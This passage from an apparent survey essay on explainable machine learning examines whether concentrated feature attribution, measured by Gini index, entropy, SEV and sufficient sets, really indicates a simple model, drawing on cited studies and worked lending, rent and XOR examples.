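In the lending example, suppose the reference is the average applicant. Changing the refused applicant's payment history to the average raises the score from 66 to 91 points, which is still too low. Changing debt relative to income to the average as well raises it to 106, which is enough for approval, so SEV− is 2. Giving the average applicant the refused applicant's payment history lowers the score from 120 to 95, which is enough for a refusal, so SEV+ is 1.

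Both versions can involve a large search, because three features give eight combinations of actual and reference values, and 20 give over a million. The software tries single features, then pairs, and so on, so it usually finishes quickly because the answer usually contains few features.

Sun and colleagues trained four models on a German credit dataset with 20 features, without trying to make the models' decisions sparse. Three of the four used up to 20 features. Mean SEV+ was between 1.00 and 1.10, and mean SEV− was between 1.29 and 1.74, so one or two features were typically enough to account for a decision, even in models that were not sparse.

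They also compared logistic regression models that predict income from US census data. One was trained with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, the usual way to get a sparse linear model. Others were trained with a penalty designed to lower SEV+ directly.

| Model | Weights equal to zero | Mean SEV+ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to have few non-zero weights | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| Trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights | 0.09% | 2.30 |
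| Trained for low SEV+ | 0% | 1.00 |

The models with the sparsest decisions used every feature. Results were weaker on some other datasets. For predictions of death in intensive care, based on 14 features, the ordinary models had a mean SEV+ between 4.27 and 5.26. Sun and colleagues conclude that training can lower SEV without reducing accuracy. This is nearly true of the census data, but on a dataset of home-equity loans, training cut a boosted-tree model's mean SEV− from 3.58 to 1.84 and its accuracy from 73% to 69%. For hospital readmissions, a linear model reached the minimum SEV− of 1.00, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 56%.

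### A low SEV is different from concentrated attribution

These results do not directly support concentration, because SEV depends on how close a case is to the boundary between the two decisions, and the attributions in the lending example do not. If the pass mark were 90 instead of 100, the two SEV values would swap, while every shortfall and share in the table would stay the same. Average payment history would bring the refused applicant to 91, a pass, so SEV− would be 1. The average applicant with this applicant's payment history would score 95, also a pass, so SEV+ would be 2.

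The difference can be extreme. Suppose an applicant scores one point below average on each of 300 factors and misses the pass mark by one point. Raising any one factor to the average would reverse the refusal, so SEV− is 1, even though attribution is spread evenly across all 300. SEV+ is 300, because the average applicant would have to lose a point on every factor to fail.

Sun and colleagues found a related gap in data on criminal reoffending, using a boosted-tree model with seven features. When they moved features to their reference values in order of SHAP or LIME attribution, they had to move about half of them, on average, before the prediction changed. The mean SEV− for this type of model was only 1.13. In the additive lending example, ordering the features by shortfall gives the shortest list. But in a model with interactions, or when the explainer uses a different baseline, the features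 with the largest attributions may not be the ones that would change the decision.

SEV also depends on the choice of reference point. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) notes that SEV tends to be small when the reference is far from the case. In its example, a 21-year-old with three years of credit history learns that 15 years would have changed the decision. This explanation names only one feature and is true of the model, but it is unrealistic because the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six. The paper proposes closer, more realistic references. For one home-equity applicant, the original method changes three features, while the proposed methods change three, two or one. The method that changes only one is designed for decision trees.

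### Sparse decisions or sparse models

Both SEV papers give a reason not to rank models by their global concentration. Sun, Wang and Rudin argue that people who have been refused a loan care more about that refusal than about the whole model, which they often can't access. It matters to them that few features account for their own decision, and these features can differ from person to person. If model B's 300 features are spread across the dataset so that only a few account for each decision, B may serve each applicant as well as A does.

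This is persuasive for people subject to decisions, but auditors and developers have to answer for the whole model. They need to know every feature that matters to somebody, and short individual explanations can hide the ones they are looking for. Sun, Chen and colleagues offer a version of SEV that leaves out features the applicant cannot change, such as age, and they acknowledge that this may obscure biases in the model. When sex and age were excluded on the reoffending data, a linear model had no such explanation for 34% of cases, because no change to the other features would reverse the prediction.

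### How many predictions a short list accounts for

In *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) measured how well a short list of features can explain a whole model. Their linear model predicts which internet users will be interested in a luxury retailer. It has several million features, each recording whether a user visited a particular web address. Earlier work found that training on a small selection of features can substantially reduce accuracy on such data, which makes it an unattractive way to simplify the model.

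They introduced the explanation curve, a graph of how many users the model still correctly classifies as interested when all but the k most important features are set to zero. If the top ten addresses are enough for 200 users, the curve has a height of 200 at k = 10. The curve counts predictions that the top k features can reproduce, which a running total of attribution does not.

Ranking features by their weight in the model can put web addresses with hardly any visitors near the top. Moeyersoms and colleagues tried two rankings that take this into account. One finds the features whose removal would change each user's classification and adds up the results over all users. The other uses approximate Shapley values. At almost every list length, both accounted for about twice as many users as the ranking by weight. They also agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 among the top 1,000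 features. The eBay address ranked first by removal, with 7% of the total importance, but 17th by weight, with 0.17%.

This is good evidence that readers can learn much more about a model from a well-chosen list than from a badly chosen one of the same length, but it isn't evidence that one model is simpler than another, because the model was the same throughout. To compare two models, one could plot a curve for each using the same data and ranking method. A model whose curve rises faster would need a shorter list to account for a given number of predictions, which is closer to what defenders of concentration want to show than a high Gini index is. The curve would still be an incomplete account of the model, because setting the other features to zero also removes any evidence against the prediction.

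### From a limit on length to a ranking of models

If all these arguments are sound, an explanation for most readers should have only a handful of items. An explanation of any model can be that short, because its writer can stop after four features. If the main features have equal shares, though, the top four hold 72% of the attribution in A but only 1.2% in B. The limits of memory and the habit of citing a few causes are reasons to keep the list short, but they don't determine how much of the model it has to cover.

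A limit on how many features a reader can manage also doesn't distinguish between models on the same side of it. If the limit is seven, a model that needs 40 features and one that needs 300 are both too much, and a model that needs three has no advantage over one that needs six. To show that one model is simpler than another because its attribution is more concentrated, we still have to show that its short list of features leaves out little that the reader needs. Even then, a model can use five features in complicated ways.

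## Does concentrated attribution mean that the model is simple?

A model can have all its attribution on one feature and still be too complicated to summarise. Suppose an insurer sets its prices by postcode alone, using a table that gives each of 1,000 postcodes its own arbitrary price. Postcode gets all the attribution, so the entropy complexity is 0, the best possible score, but the only complete description of the model is the table itself. Someone who learns that postcode raised the price of one policy by £112 can't work out the price in any other postcode.

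Conversely, a simple model can have attribution spread evenly across many features. One example is a model that outputs the average of 100 thermometer readings that all vary by the same amount. Each reading has 1% of the global attribution, which gives an entropy complexity of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 and a Gini index of 0, the worst possible scores for 100 features. Yet one sentence describes the model completely, and anyone who has read it can calculate any output or say how the output would change if one reading rose by a degree.

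Both examples are artificial, but some real models resemble the lookup table, such as the tumour-peptide models discussed earlier in which gene name receives most of the attribution. A biologist who knows only that gene name matters most still doesn't know which genes raise the prediction.

### Two models with the same attributions

Attributions also do not show how features combine. Let x₁ and x₂ be two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The XOR model outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The additive model outputs 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both models output 0 when both bits are 1, and both have an average output of 0.5, so each model's Shapley values for this input must sum to −0.5. The table gives the average output as each bit becomes known.

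| Known bits | XOR model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the XOR model, x₁ adds nothing if it joins first and −0.5 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is −0.25. In the additive model, it adds −0.25 in either order. By symmetry, the same is true of x₂, so both models have attributions of (−0.25, −0.25). But if x₁ changes from 1 to 0, the XOR model's output rises to 1 and the additive model's rises to 0.5.

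At all four possible inputs, every attribution in both models has a size of 0.25, and only the signs differ. Any measure based on shares therefore gives the two models the same score, for each prediction and for the whole dataset. Effective complexity can distinguish them because computing it involves running the model. With x₁ fixed at 1 and x₂ free to vary, the output differs from the original by 0.5 on average in the XOR model and by 0.25 in the additive one. At a tolerance of 0.3, the effective complexity is 2 for the XOR model and 1 for the additive model.

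Functional decomposition explains why the attributions match. It writes a model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus terms for pairs of features, triples and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

*Unifying Local and Global Model Explanations by Functional Decomposition* shows that in the most common version of SHAP, a feature's value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The share is half for an interaction between two features and a third for one among three. The XOR model has no main effects, only an interaction of −0.5, so each bit gets −0.25. The additive model has no interaction, and each bit gets −0.25 from its main effect. The main effects and interactions therefore can't be recovered from the SHAP values alone.

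Two features can rank equally in importance even when one is harder to explain. *Unifying Local and Global Model Explanations by Functional Decomposition* (2022) includes a test on the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄, in which x₁ and x₃ have equal SHAP importance. The paper's decomposition shows that x₁ acts alone, whereas part of the effect of x₃ depends on x₂ and x₄, so a reader needs those two values to say what a change in x₃ would do.

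*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that LIME has this limitation too, and lists remedies such as SHAP interaction values, which score pairs of features. These remedies are still not the norm. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) write in *H-Sets* that most attribution methods ignore interactions. Their method scores sets of pixels instead of single ones.

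Scoring features in groups can keep an explanation short, but it can also make a complex model look simple. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) groups features that interact strongly and gives each group a single value. Putting every feature into one group would reproduce the prediction perfectly and give an entropy of 0, but it would reveal nothing about the model. The method therefore penalises the number of interactions it allows, because otherwise this one-group explanation would always score best.

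### Separate scores for features, interactions and curves

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes three complexity scores that work for any type of model.

The number of features is how many features affect at least one prediction. To find it, the researchers replace each feature's values with other values from the data and check whether any prediction changes.

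Interaction strength is the fraction of the variation in the predictions that the main effects fail to reproduce:

interaction strength = Σ (f(x) − f_main(x))² ÷ Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

Here f_main is the constant plus all the main effects, and the sums run over the dataset. A score of 0 means that the features' effects are additive.

Main effect complexity is the number of parameters needed to approximate the main effects with straight segments. A single straight line counts as 1. For each feature, the algorithm adds segments until they capture 95% of the curve's variance or reach a limit set by the user. It then averages the parameter counts, giving more weight to features with larger effects.

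| Model | Entropy complexity | Number of features | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode table | 0 | 1 | 0 | hundreds |
| Average of 100 readings | 4.61 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0.69 | 2 | 1 | undefined |
| Additive model of two bits | 0.69 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An exact description of the postcode table takes 1,000 constants, which gives a main effect complexity of 999. With the 5% margin, the algorithm can merge some neighbouring postcodes with similar prices, but it would still need hundreds of segments if the prices are arbitrary. A user who limits it to ten segments would get a much lower score that barely reflects the table's complexity. For XOR the score is undefined, because the weighted average divides by the total variance of the main effects, which is zero.

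Together the three scores distinguish all four models, but neither the number of features nor interaction strength is reliable on its own. Ranking models by number of features, like ranking them by entropy, wrongly makes the postcode table the simplest and the average the most complex. XOR has an interaction strength of 1, meaning that main effects explain none of its behaviour, yet "1 if the bits differ" is an easy rule. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores ignore a model's structure and can be high for short decision trees. On data about superconductors, a tree with two levels and three features had an interaction strength of 0.22, while a linear model with 81 features had 0.

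Molnar and colleagues also searched for models that predict the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements, aiming for low error and low complexity at once. Two of the resulting models had almost the same error:

| Model | Mean error (on a 0–10 scale) | Features | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

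The tree is simpler by number of features. But the support vector machine, normally considered a black box, behaves almost exactly like a linear formula here, so it can be described with 11 coefficients and a constant. Raising one measurement by a given amount always changes its output by about the same amount, whereas in the tree the effect can depend on the other three features. Neither a count of features nor a concentration score reflects this difference.

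The approach is still current. Schmid (2026) calls functional decomposition a core concept of interpretable machine learning in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*. Some later work measures the parts differently. For example, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* counts the pairs of features that interact, so a slight interaction counts as much as a strong one.

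### Why people can follow linear models and small trees

In the philosophical study *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) starts from models that experts already regard as interpretable and works out what makes them so. Räz focuses on understanding the whole function a model computes, rather than one prediction. People understand a function in this sense to the extent that they can say how changing the input would change the output, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating.

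Several properties make a linear model easier to explain. It is additive, so a reader can consider one feature at a time. Each weight has a direct meaning, as in the rent formula, where another square metre adds 10 to the rent. The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A linear model with one or two features is also easy to draw.

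Generalised additive models give up the constant effect but keep the additivity. Each feature has its own curve, which a reader can plot and study separately. Decision trees have neither property, and knowing how a tree behaves in one region reveals nothing about another. People can still follow a small tree because a diagram of yes-or-no questions shows how it divides up the possible inputs. Räz concludes that linear models and trees are interpretable in different ways, and that no single mathematical property explains both.

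On this account, four factors affect interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the shape of each feature's effect, and the degree and complexity of the interactions. Of these, only the number of inputs makes the average of 100 readings hard to interpret. The postcode table has few inputs but is large, since a tree that reproduced it would need up to 1,000 branches. Räz notes that a tree without a size limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, and that such a tree is not interpretable.

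Räz partly supports the case for concentration, arguing that interpretability generally falls as the number of inputs grows, even for linear models, and that sparse models are a partial remedy. A small tree can be easy to understand even if it has thousands of possible inputs, because a reader can ignore any feature the tree never splits on. But those features have no effect on the tree's output, whereas model A's 995 minor features do affect its output.

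### Features that settle a prediction

Someone who wants to understand a single prediction might not need to understand the whole function if a few features determine the output. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding them fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

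Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a model that approves a loan if any of these is true:

- the applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education
- the applicant's credit score is above 700
- the applicant has more than 50,000 in the bank

An applicant who meets every condition has three minimal sufficient sets: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. To compare them with attributions, suppose that each of the four conditions is true half the time, independently of the others. The Shapley values then have these shares:

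| Feature | Share of attribution | Sufficient alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 36% | yes |
| Bank balance | 36% | yes |
| Age | 14% | no |
| Purpose | 14% | no |

The credit score guarantees approval by itself but has barely a third of the attribution, and it takes all four features to cover 90%. The attribution is spread out because the applicant has several good reasons for approval, not because the decision is hard to explain.

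A feature can also receive attribution when it is in none of these sets. Biradar and colleagues report that Huang and Marques-Silva found this to happen often with SHAP. For example, a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or a deposit. Half of all applicants have a guarantor and half have a deposit, independently of each other, so the average approval rate is 75%. For an applicant with a guarantor and no deposit, the guarantor alone is enough for approval. Learning that the applicant has no deposit lowers the approval rate to 50% if the guarantor is still unknown, but changes nothing once the guarantor is known. The deposit's Shapley value is the average of −0.25 and 0, or −0.125, which is a quarter of the total absolute attribution.

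The Shapley value is still correct, because having no deposit did count against the applicant before the guarantor was known. But the deposit's quarter of the attribution doesn't mean that the deposit helped settle this outcome.

### An experiment on credit decisions

In *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues compared sufficient sets with SHAP values on real data. They trained a random forest on 1,000 German loan applications with 21 features. For each application, they looked for the smallest set of features that practically fixed the prediction when the remaining features took random values from the data. They tried each feature alone, then every pair, and so on up to sets of four.

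These sets had 53.2% of the SHAP total on average, so up to four features could determine a decision even though nearly half of the attribution was on other features. In one application that the model rated as high-risk, age group, housing and job status were sufficient to determine the decision, although they had only 22% of the SHAP total and job status was outside the top eight features. It took about 11 features to cover 80% of the attribution.

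The average of 53.2% covers only the 426 of 1,000 applications that had a sufficient set of four features or fewer. Many of these had several such sets, for a total of 1,803. The researchers also scaled the SHAP values to add up to 1 with their signs included. When some values are negative, the result differs from a share of absolute attribution, which the concentration measures use.

Oesterle and colleagues also randomised the features one at a time, once in order from the lowest SHAP value to the highest and once with the sufficient set left until last. On average, predictions were about equally stable under both orders, and far more stable than under a random order, so the experiment did not show that SHAP picks the wrong features. In the high-risk application, however, five features had to be fixed under the SHAP order instead of three. SHAP values also don't indicate how many of the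 top-ranked features are enough. The search for sufficient sets does, but it took about six hours, compared with five minutes for the SHAP values.

### Short explanations with a known error

A strict sufficient set can be too long to be useful, since it has to rule out every exception. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) relax this requirement in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* by limiting the explanation to k features. They choose the features that make the model most confident in its prediction, averaged over likely values of the rest. In their experiments, slightly weaker guarantees allowed simpler explanations.

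Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate the gain with an approved loan. A strict explanation might list six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. A shorter one lists only an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, and is wrong for 2% of applicants who meet both conditions. The applicant also learns how often the shorter explanation fails, which an ordinary list of the top two attributions does not show.

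Their method also gives each listed feature a weight, and the weighted features must add up exactly to the model's output for the case. For an applicant offered an interest rate of 8%, a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history +11. Finding the best such explanation of a neural network is computationally intractable in general. The researchers therefore minimise an easier error, the average squared gap between the explanation and the model on nearby cases, and prove that

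error of the explanation ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × the easier error

Here σ controls how closely the sampled cases cluster around the original. With four features, the multiplier is 16 when the samples come from the whole space and about 1.7 when σ = 2, so the guarantee is much stronger for explanations of a small neighbourhood. In tests, Koriche and colleagues' method had lower error than LIME, whose explanations also failed to match the model's output for the case being explained.

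Such errors suggest that it would be fairer to compare models by how often explanations of a fixed length are wrong than by a Gini index. But this measures how well a short list of features accounts for individual predictions, and the lookup table would still get a perfect score, because postcode alone determines every price.

### What attributions fail to reveal about a model's behaviour

Features are usually left off the list because their attribution is small. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be badly misleading. Their theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear, as both SHAP and integrated gradients are. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average or baseline output. It is linear if, when a model has no interactions, each feature's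 attribution is the same as if the explainer had considered that feature on its own.

According to the theorem, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, any attribution for a feature is compatible with any behaviour of the output near the input. If rent depended only on area, completeness would fix the attribution for area at the predicted rent minus the average rent. If a flat's predicted rent were 960 and the average were 700, the attribution would be 260 whether the predicted rent rose, fell or stayed level as the flat got slightly bigger. The model's behaviour for very different flats can always be adjusted to keep the average at 700. Someone who sees only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss when guessing whether the output would rise or fall.

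An attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The researchers cite a clinical-trial study that inferred that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patient survival, and they argue that this inference isn't guaranteed to hold. Model A's short list has the same weakness, because some of the 995 features with tiny attributions could have a large effect on the output if their values changed slightly.

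A worst-case theorem doesn't show that trained models behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

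In SHAP's defense, it was designed to compare a case with a baseline, which may be far away, and not to predict the effect of a small change. But people trying to understand a model often want to know about small changes. The researchers recommend testing these directly by running the model many times. Under their assumptions, checking whether a model depends on ten particular pixels could take about 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a fast model.

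### Comparing models of the same type

Someone who accepts all these objections can still defend concentration as a way to compare models of the same type. Molnar and colleagues note that many established measures of complexity, such as the depth of a tree, make sense only within one class of models. If two models have no interactions and equally simple curves, there is little left to compare except how they spread attribution across features.

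Linear models fit this description, and they are the exception to the impossibility results because most explainers describe them correctly. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested explainers on models whose true feature contributions the researchers could calculate. For generalised additive models on three real datasets, SHAP was almost exact, with an error of at most 0.003 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement in direction. Across 2,000 synthetic models, the explainers' errors generally grew with the number of features and the complexity of the interactions.

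Suppose that A and B are both linear, with 1,000 independent features whose values have the same shape of distribution, and with the even split assumed earlier. Each of A's five main features has 18% of the attribution and each of the other 995 has about 0.01%. The variance of the predictions depends on the squares of these shares, so the small ones nearly vanish:

- A's five main features account for more than 99.9% of the variance in its predictions.
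- B's five largest features account for 1.7%.

This gives the missing reason to ignore A's other 995 features. They have 10% of the attribution, but in most cases their effects largely cancel out. Even if all 995 raised or lowered the prediction together, independently of the main five, they would account for only about 6% of the variance. Under these conditions, A is simpler to explain than B.

Even among linear models, the one with more concentrated attribution is not always simpler. An average of 100 readings spreads attribution as widely as possible, but it is easier to state than a formula with five unrelated weights because all its weights are equal. Concentration is a reasonable guide to simplicity when a linear model's weights follow no such pattern, as is usual when they are fitted to data.

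For other types of model, belonging to the same class guarantees much less. Two generalised additive models can have identical attribution shares while one has straight lines and the other has jagged curves. Two forests can rely on the same five features but combine them in very different ways. Neural networks are the least favourable case, because they can have any mixture of curves and interactions, and the impossibility theorem applies to them in full. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the Gini index of a network. They compared models of one type using one explainer, but did not check whether the interactions had become simpler or more complicated. The scores of Molnar and colleagues could be used to check this for models with a moderate number of meaningful features, but would be less useful for images, where the main effect of a single pixel means little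 to a reader.

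## Does the score describe the model or the explanation method?

A concentration score depends on both the explainer and the model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies four explainers to a neural network's prediction that one patient is diabetic. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well.) The table lists the features labelled in each explainer's chart.

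| Explainer | Features labelled | Body mass index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | family history, body mass index, pregnancies | towards diabetes |
| SHAP | glucose, family history, body mass index, age | against diabetes |
| LIME | glucose, body mass index, insulin, blood pressure, age | towards diabetes |
| Integrated gradients | glucose, body mass index, blood pressure, age | towards diabetes |

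Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. They rank family history first, while SHAP ranks glucose first. A doctor would see three, four or five features depending on the explainer, although the model and the patient are the same.

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared six explainers on random forests by counting how many features each needed to reach 90% of the model's accuracy. On heart-disease data, five explainers needed one feature, and the sixth, which fits a simple surrogate model around each case, needed six. On credit data, all six needed one. But a second measure in the same tables favors the surrogate method on the heart data. With five features, it reached 100%, while the versions of SHAP reached only about 20%. These results are hard to reconcile, so they are better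 evidence that the choice of explainer affects the score than that any particular explainer is more concise.

### Why explainers disagree

Explainers measure different things. In the rent formula, the slopes are 10 per square metre and −20 per kilometre, so plain gradients give distance 67% of the attribution for every flat. SHAP gives area 77% for the flat of 80 m² at 2 km, because it also accounts for how much the flat's area and distance differ from the average. If distance is measured in metres, its slope becomes −0.02 per metre and plain gradients give area 99.8%, though the rents don't change. The choice of baseline also changes the attribution, as the two baselines for integrated gradients showed for the same flat.

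Many explainers also run the model on artificial inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIME and SHAP often rely on inputs unlike any in the data, and suggests this as one cause of disagreement. For example, an explainer might combine one patient's age of 21 with another's ten pregnancies. The model's output for this imaginary patient then affects the explanation for a real one.

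Suppose a third of a bank's customers rent, a third own a home outright, and a third own a home with a mortgage. Model M outputs 1 for anyone with a mortgage. Model N outputs 1 for anyone who has a mortgage and owns a home. The two models agree on every customer, because nobody has a mortgage without a home. The table shows the SHAP shares for a customer who owns a home with a mortgage, using two ways to fill in an unknown feature.

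| Values used for an unknown feature | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Any value in the data | mortgage 100%, home 0% | mortgage 75%, home 25% |
| Only values found alongside the known feature | mortgage 87.5%, home 12.5% | mortgage 87.5%, home 12.5% |

If SHAP can combine any feature values, the calculation includes imaginary customers with a mortgage and no home. M outputs 1 for them and N outputs 0, so M has an entropy complexity of 0 and N has 0.56. If SHAP uses only realistic combinations, both models score 0.38, but home ownership gets a share of the attribution in M, which never uses it. Someone who cares only about real customers would want the two models to have the same score, but someone who wants to know which inputs each model uses might prefer different scores.

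Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs, partly because people can exploit this dependence. A developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones, and LIME or SHAP may then give the protected attribute little importance.

### Lowering the score without changing the model

Processing the attributions can easily improve a concentration score. For example, if four features have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, squaring each share and dividing by the new total makes the shares more concentrated while keeping their sum at 1.

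| Shares | Entropy complexity | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| Squared: 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.08 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Squared twice: 0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.003 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.59 |

Squaring changes neither the model nor the order of the features. The squared list also has a higher running total at every length short of the full four, which is otherwise the safest evidence that attribution is more concentrated. But squaring distorts the size of each attribution. In the rent example, squaring 200 and 60 and rescaling them to the same total of 260 would give about 239 and 21, yet resetting the area to its average lowers the predicted rent by 200, not 239.

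Bhatt and colleagues lower the entropy deliberately, by combining several explainers. A plain average doesn't always work. If one explainer puts everything on one feature and another puts everything on a different feature, each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. The researchers therefore propose two procedures:

- The stepwise procedure starts from each explanation and moves towards the average, one feature at a time, for as long as the entropy falls. It also moves from the average towards each explanation, and keeps the result with the lowest entropy.
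- The blending procedure takes each pair of explanations, finds the weighted mixture with the lowest entropy, and repeats the process with the mixtures.

For one handwritten 4, the best single explainer had an entropy of 3.688 (an effective number of 40 pixels). The stepwise procedure lowered the entropy to 3.575 (36 pixels), and the blending procedure lowered it to 3.208 (25 pixels). The image and the network were the same in all three cases.

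Blending explanations can give a lower entropy than the best single explainer only if the explainers give some feature opposite signs, because positive and negative values can then cancel. For example, an equal mixture of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.25) is (0.75, 0), which has an entropy of 0. In the diabetes case, a mixture of SHAP and LIME could remove body mass index entirely, because its SHAP value counts against the diagnosis and its LIME value counts towards it. A reader who saw only the mixture would probably conclude that body mass index doesn't matter, and would miss the conflict between the two explanations.

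In the extreme case, an explainer could put all the attribution on age for every patient and every model. The entropy of its attributions would always be 0, so it couldn't be used to tell whether one model is simpler than another. Low entropy is evidence about a model only if the explanation is also faithful to that model.

But faithfulness tests can miss a distortion. Bhatt and colleagues score faithfulness as a correlation. If the four shares above are exactly right for an additive model, the score is 1, and squaring the shares lowers it only to 0.98. The choice of baseline can also change which explainer looks more faithful. On census data, integrated gradients scored 0.47 and plain gradients 0.30 with a baseline of zero, but 0.33 and 0.53 with the average as the baseline.

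Rawal and colleagues add that a test that alters the inputs can favour particular explainers. With certain alterations, the test becomes the same calculation as SHAP or LIME, and that explainer gets a perfect score. Their alternative, AXE, takes the few features with the largest attributions and finds the real cases most similar to the patient on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for those cases match the one for the patient. AXE would expose the explainer that always chooses age, unless age alone predicts the output. It would not detect squaring, because it uses only the ranking of the attributions.

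### Adversarial training changes the model itself

Some differences in concentration do come from the model. Chalasani and colleagues studied this mathematically for networks with a single layer, which compute a weighted sum of the features and pass it through a fixed function. Logistic regression is one example. For these networks, integrated gradients have an exact formula:

attribution of feature i = (output − baseline output) × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ)

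Here wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value and uᵢ its baseline value. A feature with a weight of zero gets no attribution, so training that pushes many weights towards zero also concentrates the attributions.

Adversarial training tends to do this to weak features. Define a feature's strength as half the distance between its averages in the two classes, with a minus sign if its weight points the wrong way. During training, the adversary may shift every feature by up to ε. For a feature that is independent of the others within each class, Chalasani and colleagues prove that in an average training step

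growth in the size of the weight ≤ c × (strength − ε)

where c is never negative and depends on how badly the model is currently doing. With ε = 0.1, a feature with a strength of 0.02 has a limit of −0.08c, so its weight shrinks. A feature with a strength of 0.5 has a limit of 0.4c, so its weight can still grow. A small difference between the classes is of little use when an adversary can erase it. In ordinary training ε is 0, so weak features don't face this pressure.

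The theorem describes an average training step rather than the finished model, and it doesn't cover deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues therefore ran experiments with deep networks on images and logistic regression on tabular data. They compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty, the usual way to push many weights to zero. The table gives the change in the Gini index under integrated gradients and the loss of accuracy, both relative to ordinary training.

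| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Clothing | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| Mushrooms (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spam (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

A version of SHAP for deep networks gave similar gains of 0.06 on the digits and 0.08 on the clothing, so the effect is not limited to integrated gradients. On the two tabular datasets, the L1 penalty did almost as well, and on the spam data it reduced accuracy much less. In the image networks, the penalty hardly changed the Gini index. Small weights lead directly to small attributions in a single-layer model, but the link seems to be much weaker in a deep one.

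In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) ran a similar comparison with tighter controls. They kept the other training settings the same and averaged the Gini index over 1,000 test images that every model classified correctly. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary training first, then for adversarial training.

| Dataset | Gini, plain gradients | Gini, integrated gradients | Accuracy |
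|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 89.9% → 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 90.9% → 80.5% |
| ImageNette (photographs in ten classes) | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 96.3% → 70.8% |

Attribution became more concentrated in every case, but accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points, so the models in each pair were not equally good. The explanations also became less stable, varying more even when the output barely changed.

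The choice of explanation method sometimes mattered more than the training. For the ordinary clothing model, switching from plain to integrated gradients raised the Gini index by 0.23, nearly four times the gain from adversarial training under integrated gradients. A researcher who used integrated gradients for the ordinary model (0.77) and plain gradients for the adversarial one (0.74) would rank the two models in the wrong order.

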